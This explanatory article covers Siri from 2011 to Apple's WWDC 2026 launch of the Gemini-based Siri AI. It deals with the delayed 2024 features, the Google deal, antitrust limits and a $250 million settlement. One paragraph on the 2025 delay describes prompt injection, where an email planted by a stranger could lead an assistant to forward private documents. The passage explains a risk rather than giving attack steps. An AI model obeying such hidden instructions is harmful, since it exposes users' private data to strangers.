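# Siri AI, Apple's Gemini-based assistant: its origins, announcement at WWDC 2026, technology and release

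## Siri from its launch in 2011 to the missed promises of 2024 and 2025

Siri, the voice assistant on the iPhone and Apple's other devices, answers or carries out requests that users speak or type. Apple (2026) introduced a rebuilt version called Siri AI on June 8, 2026, at WWDC, its yearly conference for software developers. Siri AI runs on models that Apple developed with Google from the technology behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Apple released it on September 14, 2026, with iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's operating system, and labeled it a beta, meaning that the company still considers it unfinished.

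Apple had announced much of this before. In June 2024 it promised a Siri that could search a user's messages and mail, work with whatever was on the screen and operate apps. That September it used those abilities to advertise a new iPhone, and in March 2025 it admitted that they were not ready. The promise was hard to keep largely because of how Siri had worked until then.

### How the old Siri worked

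Siri began as the product of a small company that Apple bought in 2010. Apple put it on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, in English, French and German, and called that version a beta too. It could place calls, send texts and email, set up meetings and reminders, take notes, search the web and give directions. Apple (2011) gave "Remind me to call Mom when I get home" as one of its sample requests at the launch. Klie (2011) explained in *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S* that Siri worked out which app to use from the type of query.

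The reminder about Mom shows how Siri worked. Speech recognition turned the sound into text, and the software sorted the text into one of the kinds of request its programmers had prepared for, here a reminder. A reminder needed a subject and a time or place. The software took these from the sentence, looking up "Mom" in the address book and "home" among the user's saved addresses, and passed the completed form to the app. For facts, it drew on outside sources such as weather feeds, business reviews and the question-answering service WolframAlpha. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, had tried a version from before Apple's launch. In a review cited in The Kurzweil Library's *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (2011), he thought it might be very useful, but only for a very limited set of functions.

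Siri still worked on the same principle more than a decade later. In March 2023 the New York Times, in a passage quoted by MacStories, described Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems." Each could handle a finite list of questions and requests, and responded to anything else with an apology. John Burkey, an engineer whom Apple had asked to improve Siri in 2014, told the newspaper that the assistant relied on a monolithic database, which took weeks to update with new capabilities. A longer extract in Firstpost mentions that the database contained a gigantic list of words. The Ringer had already written in 2016 that Siri's new features often arrived late. This design probably explains some of the slowness that people criticized.

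Such a system could fail on even a trivial question if the wording was unusual. In March 2025 users on Reddit found that Siri could not answer "What month is it?" John Gruber, who has written about Apple on his site Daring Fireball for more than two decades, reported in the site's *Linked List* (2025) that he got the same failure on an iPhone 16 Pro running a test version of the newest software. When one user asked "What month is it currently?" instead, Siri replied, "It is 2025." Apple had evidently provided for questions about the date, and the extra word sent this one to the wrong entry.

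Follow-up questions failed for a related reason. The form for a request had blanks for the details of that request and little else. A word like "there" or "it" refers to something in an earlier sentence, so the software could not fill the blank unless a programmer had foreseen that particular sequence.

### What a language model changes

When Gruber put the word "ChatGPT" in front of his question about the month, Siri passed it to OpenAI's chatbot, which answered correctly each time after a few extra seconds. ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers train such a model by having it predict how passages continue in enormous amounts of text. After each prediction, they slightly adjust its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. They don't write out a list of permitted requests. A model trained on thousands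 of phrasings of the same question usually responds to them alike, and because it processes the earlier conversation with each new request, it can identify what "there" refers to.

Language models have drawbacks that the old design did not, including their size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with three billion parameters takes up six gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a phone, and the most capable models are many times larger. A company can therefore run a small model on the device, which keeps the user's data there and works without a connection, or send the request to a large model on a server, which usually gives better answers but means that personal data leaves the phone. Apple chose to do both. According to Apple's transcript of the 2024 keynote, the system first checks whether the device can process a request by itself. If it cannot, the device sends only the data relevant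 to the task to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple built for this purpose.

The other drawback is reliability. A language model can produce different words each time for the same input, and it can produce a fluent answer that is false. A system that looks up a form either finds the entry or fails visibly, but a model that has picked the wrong email will give the wrong arrival time as confidently as the right one.

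A language model by itself also can't access a person's mail or send a photo. It needs software to find the relevant data and supply it to the model, and other software to carry out the actions the model selects. Apple promised these two additions in 2024.

### The promises of June 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its name for all the generative AI features in its operating systems, at WWDC on June 10, 2024. Many of the promised features were modest, such as tools for rewriting a paragraph, notification summaries and custom emoji. The more ambitious ones involved Siri, which Apple said was receiving 1.5 billion voice requests a day.

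Personal context was meant to let Siri find and use information in the user's messages, emails, photos, files and calendar. It relied on what Apple called a semantic index, a catalog on the device that organizes items from different apps so that software can search them by meaning. When a user made a request, the system would find the relevant items in the index and give them to the language model along with the request. In its press release, Apple (2024) gave the example "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended," which Siri was supposed to carry out even if the user didn't remember whether Jamie had sent a text or an email.

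On-screen awareness would let Siri work with whatever was on the device's screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card," and Siri would find the address in the open message. Finally, Apple promised that Siri would be able to take hundreds of new actions inside Apple's own apps and other companies'. This relied on App Intents, a programming framework that developers use to specify which actions their apps offer the system. Kelsey Peterson, who presented the Siri part of the keynote, described a series of these actions in which Siri would find photos of a friend in a pink coat, improve one when the user said "Make this photo pop," and then add it to a note in a different app.

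Peterson's main demonstration combined several of these abilities. She was picking up her mother at the airport and asked Siri when the flight was landing. Siri took the flight details from an email her mother had sent, checked them against live flight tracking and gave the current arrival time. When she asked, "What's our lunch plan?", Siri found a reservation that her mother had mentioned in a text message and that Peterson had never put in her calendar. She then asked how long it would take to get there from the airport, which required Siri to remember the restaurant and use the Maps app. Peterson said that doing all this herself would have taken minutes and probably a call to her mother.

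Most people would follow those three questions without effort, so it is easy to underrate them. Gruber's later Daring Fireball article, *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), goes through the first in detail. Siri could already link "Mom" to a contact. But the mailbox may also hold messages about a flight she took in 2019 and another from last December, so the system has to identify the current trip. Then it has to look up that flight's status and get it right every time. A wrong arrival time of 4:30 would annoy the driver if she lands at 7:30, or leave her waiting at the airport for three hours if she landed at 1:30.

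Apple distinguished between the features coming soon and those coming later, though a casual viewer could have missed it. Peterson said that the first changes would be available as soon as people began using Apple Intelligence: a new look, better handling of stumbles and follow-ups, typed requests, and help with device features. To demonstrate a follow-up, she asked for the weather at Muir Beach, corrected herself to Muir Woods, and then had Siri schedule a hike "there." Personal context, on-screen awareness and the new actions were to arrive over the next year. The press release was less consistent. Its main text mostly used the future tense for these features, but two picture captions used the present tense, although no software available to the public in June 2024 had them. Apple wrote in one caption that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps," and in the other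 that it "is able to" find the details of an upcoming flight.

### The iPhone 16 advertisement

In September 2024 Apple released three advertisements for the iPhone 16 Pro with the actor Bella Ramsey. No Apple Intelligence features would be available when the phone went on sale, as BetaNews complained at the time in *Apple intelligence delay*; the first were due in October, as a beta. Two of the advertisements showed email summaries and videos made from personal photos, features that did follow within months.

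The other one, "More personal Siri," depended on personal context. Ramsey sees a man approaching, cannot recall his name, and asks Siri for the name of the man from an earlier meeting at the Cafe Grenel. Siri supplies it at once, presumably from a calendar entry, an email or a message. Gruber (2025), in *Linked List*, recalled seeing the commercial a lot during that autumn's baseball playoffs and football games. Anyone who bought the phone because of the commercial did so before Apple had finished the feature.

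The first Siri commercials, in 2011, were a partial precedent. They carried the small print "sequences shortened," and The Ringer wrote five years later that the Siri in them was not real. But those commercials exaggerated how smoothly an existing product ran, while in 2024 customers could not get the advertised product at all.

### The delay of March 2025

Apple updates iOS on a yearly schedule. It presents a new version at WWDC in June and immediately gives developers an unfinished copy, the developer beta, so that they can adapt their apps. A public beta, which anyone can install but which may still have faults, follows in the summer, and the finished version comes out in September. Smaller updates, each with its own betas, add features until the next summer. iOS 18 came out in September 2024, and by early March 2025 developers were testing its fourth update, iOS 18.4, which contained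 none of the promised Siri features.

On Friday, March 7, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy gave Gruber a statement. In it, Apple listed what it had delivered, including typed requests and the link to ChatGPT, and admitted that the more personal Siri features needed more time than it had planned. The company now expected to release them "in the coming year." Gruber pointed out that Apple counts its software years from one WWDC to the next, and that a release in a late iOS 18 update would still have met the original schedule. The statement therefore had to mean the next version at the earliest.

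Apple rarely delays products it has announced. Gruber lists three earlier cases: the white iPhone 4, which was ten months late; the first AirPods, which slipped from October to December 2016; and AirPower, a charging mat that Apple announced in September 2017 and abandoned in March 2019. None of them mattered as much to the company's plans as Siri did in 2025. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) judged that the features already released were mostly nice to have and that the missing ones had caused the most excitement the year before.

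Apple then began to correct its marketing. It set the Cafe Grenel film to private on YouTube but left the other two up, as Hall reported for the news site 9to5Mac. Gruber (2025) reported that by March 12 Apple had added a notice to its iPhone pages that it was still working on personal context, on-screen awareness and actions inside apps, and would deliver them in "a future software update," with no year given. Later that spring the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, criticized Apple for the words "Available Now." According to McKay, in *Apple Pulls “Available Now” Claim from AI Ads After Watchdog Probe*, the division concluded that Apple's claim could reasonably be taken to mean that the new Siri, among other features, was available when the phone went on sale. Apple disagreed with the findings but dropped the claim. Buyers brought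 a class action over the delay.

### Gruber's criticism

Gruber had taken the news calmly on the Friday, thinking it better to ship late than to ship something unreliable. Five days later he published a much angrier essay, *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (Gruber, 2025). He was angry partly at himself, for having missed the signs. In the essay, he divides announced features into four stages. In the first, the company's own staff demonstrate the feature to reporters; in the second, reporters may try it under supervision; in the third, it is out as a beta; and in the fourth, ordinary customers have it. With each stage, people outside the company can better judge how much of the feature exists.

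After the 2024 keynote, Gruber had attended small briefings where Apple staff demonstrated Writing Tools, photo editing and custom emoji. When one of them used Writing Tools to make an email friendlier, Gruber asked whether every group of visitors saw the same result. The employee said no and ran it again, and a few words changed, which showed that the demonstration was live. Apple staff could already demonstrate in June 2024 every Apple Intelligence feature that had reached customers by March 2025, but they could not demonstrate personal context, on-screen awareness or in-app actions. Apple gave no live demonstration of these three features at WWDC or at the iPhone launch in September, and it did not invite anyone to see them when it announced the delay. Gruber called them vaporware and described the keynote segment as a concept video, of a kind Apple had not published since the 1990s. He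 thought Apple had squandered its credibility, and he asked who had decided to promise the features and then to advertise them.

The pattern he found is strong evidence about how ready the features were, since everything Apple could show shipped and the features it would not show did not. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that Apple could not demonstrate those features because they did not work. A company may refuse to demonstrate software live even if it works most of the time, because it might fail in front of an audience.

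Two days after the essay, Mark Gurman reported for Bloomberg on a meeting of the Siri staff at which Robby Walker, a senior director, called the delays ugly and embarrassing. Walker also said that promoting the technology before it was ready had made matters worse, according to the part of Gurman's report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). In another passage, highlighted by the programmer Willison (2025), Walker told the staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time.

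So by March 2025 the software existed and could be tested, but it failed between a fifth and a third of the time. If each of the three questions in a demonstration like Peterson's succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed in about half of the attempts. At a success rate of two-thirds, all three would succeed in about three attempts in ten. A film crew can repeat a demonstration until it works, but a driver on the way to the airport needs the answers the first time. Willison considered such a failure rate unacceptable in a consumer product, and guessed that it was related to the small models that fit on a phone.

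A few days earlier, Willison had suggested security as another possible reason for the delay, and Gruber took up the idea. An assistant that reads a user's mail and can also act for the user is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it mistakes text hidden in an email, web page or file for the user's instructions. A stranger could send a message telling the assistant to forward private documents, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish that message from a real request. AI companies could reduce the risk in 2025, but none had eliminated it. Gruber concluded that Apple might never be able to ship what it had promised. Apple did not confirm that year that security had held the features back, and Walker spoke of quality.

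### Apple's explanation: a first architecture that was not reliable enough

In June 2025, after that year's WWDC, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, gave their account in interviews with the editors of two technology sites. Federighi told them that Apple had been working on two versions of the system under the new Siri. The first, V1, was running inside the company as the 2024 conference approached. *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) reports that the keynote videos showed V1 and that Apple had "high confidence that we could deliver it" by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring.

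For months after the conference, Apple's engineers worked to make V1 handle more app actions and search better, but the quality fell short of what they wanted. Federighi said more time would not have fixed this because the architecture itself was too limited. During the spring, the company decided to move to V2, a second version it had been developing alongside V1. Federighi said this was not a fresh start, since V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and V2 extended the same approach to all of Siri. He did not describe the other half, but in V1 the new language-model parts probably handled some requests and the older software the rest, so errors could occur where the two met.

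Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked the two men whether Apple had a working version of the features when it showed them. "We were filming real working software, with a real large language model," Federighi answered, according to MacRumors (2025). Joswiak rejected the idea that it had been "demoware," software made only to be shown. Federighi also said that Apple had wanted Siri to be "really, really reliable" but had not reached that standard in the time it expected. He told the YouTube presenter iJustine that the features worked internally, but not well enough to ship, according to AppleInsider (2025).

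9to5Mac's *Siri vaporware dispute continues, as high-profile commenters hit back at Apple* reported that Gruber stood by his charge and that other commentators, including M.G. Siegler, joined him. Much of the dispute is over words, because both accounts can be true of the same software. A film of a working program proves that it worked at least once. Federighi's version fits Walker's failure rates, and if it is right, Gruber went too far in suspecting that the features might have been complete fiction. But nobody outside Apple has confirmed that version, and it does not answer Gruber's main complaint, that Apple promised the features without letting any independent observer see them run. By Federighi's dates, the company did not expect to deliver the features before December 2024, but it was already using them to sell phones in September.

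Federighi's explanation is also purely technical. That April, more than half a dozen former employees of Apple's AI group had instead blamed poor leadership, in a report by Wayne Ma of The Information excerpted by Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). They described Walker as a manager who was reluctant to take risks. The two explanations could both be true, since managers choose architectures and decide how long to keep them.

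In the same round of interviews, Federighi told Ulanoff that building a chatbot "was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal." (The Siri AI of 2026 does hold chatbot-style conversations and keeps a record of past ones.) He said V2 was running inside Apple and joked that he could demonstrate it, but he did not. This time Apple would not give a date until it had software of the right quality ready for people to try. *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) did report Apple's clarification that "in the coming year" meant 2026, after the release of iOS 26 in autumn 2025.

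## How Apple rebuilt Siri and turned to Google, March 2025 to May 2026

By the time Federighi and Joswiak gave those interviews, Siri had a new head. On March 20, 2025, less than two weeks after Apple admitted the delay, Gurman reported that Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of Apple's Vision Pro headset, would take over the Siri team from John Giannandrea. Giannandrea, a former Google executive, had joined Apple in 2018 and ran its AI work. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development," according to MacRumors' summary of Gurman's report, *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks* (2025). *Apple makes changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) also mentioned underwhelming device sales. About a month later, Apple was preparing to take a robotics project away from Giannandrea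 too, according to a Bloomberg article that Fortune reprinted.

Giannandrea kept the research and the language models, so the assistant and the models it depended on now had different heads. On December 1, 2025, Apple (2025) announced that he was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya took over the models. He had spent 16 years at Google, where he ended up leading the engineering of its Gemini assistant, and had then moved to Microsoft. At Apple he became a vice president, one rank below Giannandrea, and reported to Federighi, who was already overseeing the new Siri and was now responsible for the models too. Bloomberg had reported almost a month before Subramanya's appointment that Apple and Google were finalizing their agreement, so his hiring probably did not bring it about.

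### Rockwell's explanation

Shortly after the WWDC keynote in June 2026, Rockwell told a group of journalists why the new Siri had taken so long. In remarks quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that in 2025 Apple had built a working first version that added tool calling and was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri."

In tool calling, developers give a language model a list of functions, such as searching the mail or looking up a flight, and describe the information each one needs. When the model cannot answer a request from the text it already has, it produces the name of a function and its input values. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the input of the model, which then either calls another function or answers the user. For Peterson's question about her mother's flight, the model would call the mail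 search first, then use the flight number from the result in a second call. A model with tools can work out such a sequence from the request, whereas the old Siri's programmers had to foresee it.

Rockwell said the first version did not deliver the experience Apple wanted. The company instead chose another design it had, which required much more extensive changes. He said of the old Siri that the team "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up." TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) called it debatable whether this explanation was satisfying, since a company with Apple's talent and plenty of rival models to look at arguably should have known from the start what an AI assistant needed.

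Rockwell's account broadly matches the one Federighi had given a year earlier, in which Apple had two designs and decided in 2025 to take the more ambitious one. But Federighi had denied that Apple was starting over, while Rockwell described a teardown. They also gave different reasons for the change. Federighi blamed V1's unreliability, whereas Rockwell said the first version worked but fell short of the vision. The failure rates that Walker gave his staff in March 2025 fit Federighi's reason better.

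Neither man's account covers the whole delay. Rockwell said his team rebuilt Siri on top of the models that Subramanya had just described, which came out of the work with Google. Apple decided on the new design in the spring of 2025 but was still negotiating with Google that November, so the team worked on the rebuild for at least half a year without a final decision on the model that would run it.

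### The choice of a model

The public first heard of that decision on June 30, 2025, when Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) reported that Apple was considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the maker of Claude, instead of its own. Apple had asked both companies to train versions that could run on its cloud infrastructure for testing. Investors seem to have liked the idea. Apple's shares, which had been down earlier in the day, closed 2 percent higher, according to Reuters' *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal* (2025).

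The requirement that the model run in Apple's cloud made this arrangement different from Apple's existing one with OpenAI. When Siri sends a question to ChatGPT, the user first agrees to it, and OpenAI's model writes the answer. That is acceptable for a question about what month it is, but not for an assistant that reads the user's mail all day, because the other company would receive the mail. Running the model on Apple's own servers can keep the data there, but the supplier has to adapt its model to Apple's machines and let Apple run it, which is difficult to ask of a competitor.

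Apple could also have waited for its own models. The largest one running on its servers had 150 billion parameters, and the one on its devices had 3 billion, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. Apple's models team was developing a trillion-parameter model and hoped to have it ready for consumers as early as 2026, but the team was losing people, including its head. Rockwell, the main customer for Apple's models, also oversaw the search for an outside supplier, a project Apple called Glenwood.

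In the summer of 2025, Apple leaned toward Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly considering using tech from OpenAI or Anthropic* (2025). By early November, Apple had chosen Google. 9to5Mac relayed Gurman's report that the deciding factor was price rather than model quality. Open, an Indian magazine, listed other reported reasons: Gemini did better in sustained testing, Google trained a custom version for Apple, and that version could run securely on Apple's servers.

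OpenAI may have chosen not to compete for the deal. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that in the autumn of 2025 it had made "a conscious decision" not to supply Apple with a custom model, because it wanted to concentrate on a device of its own. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* quotes this but cautions that the wording doesn't establish that Apple ever made an offer. After Google won the contract, OpenAI also had a reason to say it had never wanted it. Still, the motive is believable, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters in December that he saw Apple as the company's main long-term rival, according to Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*.

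### The statement of January 12, 2026

Apple and Google announced the agreement with little ceremony. Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball (2026) that the first statement had apparently gone only to the business channel CNBC, and that Google then posted a slightly more detailed one on X. The full text, which Google (2026) also put on its blog, is two paragraphs long.

In it, the companies announced a "multi-year collaboration" under which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including "a more personalized Siri coming this year." The companies said Apple had concluded after "careful evaluation" that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models." Apple Intelligence would continue to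 run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, and Apple would keep its privacy standards.

Apple called Google's technology the most capable foundation for Apple's own models, which is a narrower claim than calling Gemini the most capable model. A foundation can be better because the supplier is willing to customize it or lets it run where the buyer wants. "Capable" doesn't cover price, but a company is unlikely to announce that its new supplier was cheaper. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that because Google owns its cloud, it may have been able to give guarantees on privacy and intellectual property that OpenAI or Anthropic could not match.

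The companies did not disclose the price, the length of the agreement or the size of the model. They also did not say which of Siri's tasks would use Google's technology, how they would divide the development work, or in which month users would get the personalized Siri. On Apple's January 29 earnings call, transcribed by Six Colors (2026), Ben Reitzes of Melius asked how Apple had reached its decision and whether it might also get a share of revenue, as it does from Google search. Cook repeated that Google's technology was the most capable foundation and said of the terms, "we're not releasing the details of that." He told another analyst that the models behind the personalized Siri were "a collaboration with Google" and that Apple would continue some work independently.

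A third analyst asked whether the agreement changed Apple's plans for its private servers, but Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, would not discuss it. The question was reasonable because the statement mentioned both Google's "cloud technology" and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. A few days later, Google's chief executive, Pichai, told investors on the *Q4 earnings call* that Google was Apple's "preferred Cloud provider," but he did not explain how much of Siri's computing this would involve.

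### The reported price and size

The best-known figures about the agreement come from anonymous sources. On November 5, 2025, more than two months before the announcement, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) put the price at about $1 billion a year and the size of the Google model at 1.2 trillion parameters, which would make it eight times the size of Apple's largest model in use. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 2.4 terabytes of memory, so it could only run on servers. Bloomberg's sources also said that the Google model would summarize information and plan how to carry out complex tasks for Siri, while Apple's own models would continue to handle some other functions.

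Both figures were reported before Apple and Google had completed the agreement, and the companies confirmed neither when they announced it. In January, the Financial Times partly supported the reported price of a billion dollars a year. Its source, quoted by 9to5Mac, said Apple could pay Google several billion dollars over time under a cloud computing contract. That total is consistent with the reported price, but also with quite different annual amounts. 9to5Mac noted that Google pays Apple more than 20 times that price for its place in search.

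The size is harder to assess because there may have been more than one model. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which draws largely on Bloomberg's reports, describes the 1.2-trillion-parameter model as version 10 of the Apple Foundation Models. It also mentions a more capable version 11, due later in 2026, that might run on Google's servers, so the widely repeated 1.2 trillion figure may describe an intermediate version.

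Bloomberg had also reported in November that the new Siri was on track for the spring of 2026, and in January observers still expected the first results then. Apple did not release it that spring. This time the company had publicly committed only to 2026, so it did not break a promise. But if Bloomberg's sources were right, spring 2026 was the second target Apple had missed. Federighi had said the company originally hoped to deliver the new Siri by the spring of 2025.

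### Exclusivity and the Google search case

A Google spokesperson confirmed on the day of the announcement that the agreement is not exclusive, according to the Oman Observer's *Apple teams up with Google for AI in its products* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Apple remained free to use other companies' models, and it said its existing link to ChatGPT would not change, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) noted.

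Google had legal reasons to avoid exclusivity. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through agreements that made its search engine the default on other companies' products, including Apple's. In September 2025 he prohibited exclusive contracts for the distribution of Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. He declined to make Google sell Chrome or to ban its payments to partners altogether.

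Mehta put the details into a final judgment on December 5, about five weeks before the announcement with Apple. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from paying a device maker on condition that it keeps out competitors' generative AI products. Any contract in which Google pays to place its own AI products on devices in the United States must end within a year. One paragraph specifically allows Google to pay Apple to make a Google AI product the default in Siri, but that contract must also expire after a year and expressly permit Apple to promote other companies' products. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) explained that yearly renegotiation gives competitors, especially in generative AI, a chance to bid.

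A multi-year agreement about Siri seems to conflict with that limit, but this depends on whether the model inside Siri counts as a Google AI product that Google is paying to place. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta defined a generative AI product partly as one whose main purposes include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. The new Siri answers such questions, but it is Apple's product, and Apple reportedly pays Google. That looks more like buying a component than selling a default position, and the companies presumably read it that way, since they announced a multi-year term so soon after the judgment. The other reading has some support, because Mehta rejected Google's proposed definitions partly on the grounds that they might have excluded everything except mobile apps that people use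 directly.

Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, thinks the formal terms matter less than the position Google has gained. In Bloomberg Law's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), she writes that the search agreements also left users free to choose another search engine, but almost nobody did. Apple would not switch even when Microsoft offered it all of the search revenue from Bing. Singh argues that users can at least change their search engine, while it is unclear whether they will ever be able to change the model under Siri. She also expects Apple to lose interest in building a competing model, as Mehta found it had with a search engine.

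Singh considers the objection that a model is just a part, like the camera lens in a phone, which nobody expects to choose. She answers that models shape people's access to information far too much for the comparison to hold. But she does not discuss that Apple can change model suppliers without asking users to change their habits, because they see only Siri. Apple's incentives also differ from those in its search deal with Google. Google paid Apple to keep its search engine, so leaving would have cost Apple billions of dollars. If Apple pays a billion dollars a year for Gemini, it would save money by leaving. Bloomberg's sources said that Apple's managers hoped to replace Gemini with their own model. Singh's prediction about Apple's incentives will be easier to judge if that model appears.

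### The class action

Meanwhile, Apple faced lawsuits over the version of Siri it had abandoned. Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The buyers accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. They said they had paid extra for AI features that Apple marketed as ready when they were not, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). AFP's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026) quotes their allegation that the advertised capabilities "did not exist at the time, do not exist now."

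Federighi's statement that Apple had filmed real working software would have been central to a trial. It might not have decided the case, because a buyer who can't use a feature has much the same complaint whether or not it runs in Apple's offices. The parties settled before a court could rule, reaching an agreement in December 2025, according to AppleInsider, and submitting the terms on May 5, 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their motion that continuing would have been risky, in part because Apple had advertised through so many channels and because the features might eventually arrive. Apple said it expected to deliver additional Siri features in future updates at no extra cost.

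The settlement covers roughly 36 million iPhone 16 and iPhone 15 Pro devices that people in the United States bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, according to The Next Web. Apple promised the features in its keynote on the first of those dates and announced the delay three weeks before the second. Owners can claim $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people file claims.

Those amounts depend on most owners not applying. Divided among all 36 million devices, the $250 million fund would pay about $7 each, before lawyers' fees and administrative costs. Even without those deductions, it could pay $25 each for at most 10 million devices, a little over a quarter of the total, or $95 each for at most about 2.6 million (7 percent).

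UPI's *Apple reaches $250m settlement over AI claims* noted that a judge still had to approve the terms when the parties filed them. JBizNews' *Apple Pays $250 Million to Settle Lawsuit Over Siri AI Features* (2026) gave June 17 as the date of the final approval hearing. The date may be right, but the hearing was probably not for final approval, because the parties had asked only for preliminary approval. After that, class members normally receive notice and have time to object before the judge makes a final decision.

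## What Apple announced on June 8, 2026

On June 8, 2026, less than five weeks after lawyers filed the settlement over the missing Siri features, Apple announced those features again at WWDC as part of a larger product, Siri AI. Rockwell introduced it as "an entirely new version of Siri," according to the transcript in WWDC Index's *Keynote* (2026). Apple issued separate press releases on the assistant, on all of that year's new software (Apple's *WWDC26*, 2026), and on Apple Intelligence. In the last of these, Apple (2026) described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models."

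The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reports that developers could install a test version the same day but had to join a waitlist to use Siri AI. Apple had never let people outside the company try the Siri features it promised in 2024, so the new announcement deserved more trust even before the first reviews.

### Starting a request and continuing it

Users can start Siri AI as before, by saying "Hey Siri" or pressing the iPhone's side button. They can also swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the black area around the front camera, and type. On the iPad and Mac, Apple built the assistant into Spotlight, the search box for finding files and apps. Spotlight detects when someone types a question and offers to send it to Siri. Mac users can also Control-click a file, an image or some text and ask about it. Siri AI also works through AirPods, the Apple Watch and CarPlay,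 Apple's software for car screens. People wearing the Vision Pro headset only need to look at a floating 3D image of Siri and start speaking.

Rockwell's first demonstration was deliberately simple. He asked when the singer Suki Waterhouse was playing in San Francisco, and Siri gave the date, July 26. When he asked about tickets, it told him he had to enter a lottery. He then said, "Remind me to sign up when the lottery opens." The old Siri could also set reminders, but Rockwell hadn't said when the lottery would open, so Siri AI presumably took the date from what it had just found on the web.

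Such answers rely on what Apple calls world knowledge. The system searches the web for current information, and a model on Private Cloud Compute writes an answer from the results. Apple's examples include when and where to see the next solar eclipse. Siri AI can answer questions on almost any topic, and the user can follow up on nearly every answer.

Justin Titi, another Apple presenter, demonstrated a longer conversation with Siri. He asked for the schedule of the World Cup's opening weekend, then pulled the short answer down to open a larger window. For a party during Brazil's match against Morocco, he asked for typical dishes from both countries, and Siri listed some with pictures. He asked which dessert Maria had mentioned recently, and Siri found a message mentioning her coconut cookies. He then told Siri to "bring this together" in a menu and send it to a group chat, and he checked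 the draft before it went out.

"Bring this together" makes sense only with the earlier parts of the conversation, so the old Siri could not have carried it out. Titi's example also combined information from the web with a private message, which an ordinary chatbot can do only if the user copies the message into it or gives it access. On a Mac, he selected three differently formatted price quotes for a garden shed and asked Siri to compare them, which it did in a table. He then asked which shed would solve an electrical problem that his son had mentioned, and Siri found the son's message and recommended one. It also drafted an email asking the supplier to deliver sooner.

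### The Siri app

Apple made a separate Siri app that opens with an overview of past conversations. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, copies these to the user's other devices, so someone can start a conversation on an iPhone and finish it on a Mac. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, based on the public beta, adds that users can attach images and documents, search their history, and pin or rename conversations. They can keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever. Siri does not save some short commands, such as setting a timer.

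Federighi had insisted a year earlier that Apple was not building a chatbot. When journalists raised this after the keynote, he said Apple saw Siri as a conversational tool that people use in the middle of other tasks, "not as a separate chatbot". Apple had gone back and forth on how users should return to an old conversation, he said, and had concluded that an app was the most natural place to look, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI*. Rockwell demonstrated this by asking Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food and swiped down to continue the conversation in the app.

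An app with a text field, attachments and a list of earlier conversations is a chatbot by any usual definition, even if Siri also does other things and Federighi has a point about where most conversations are supposed to begin. Apple seems to have changed Siri more than it has changed the way it describes Siri.

### ChatGPT and other assistants

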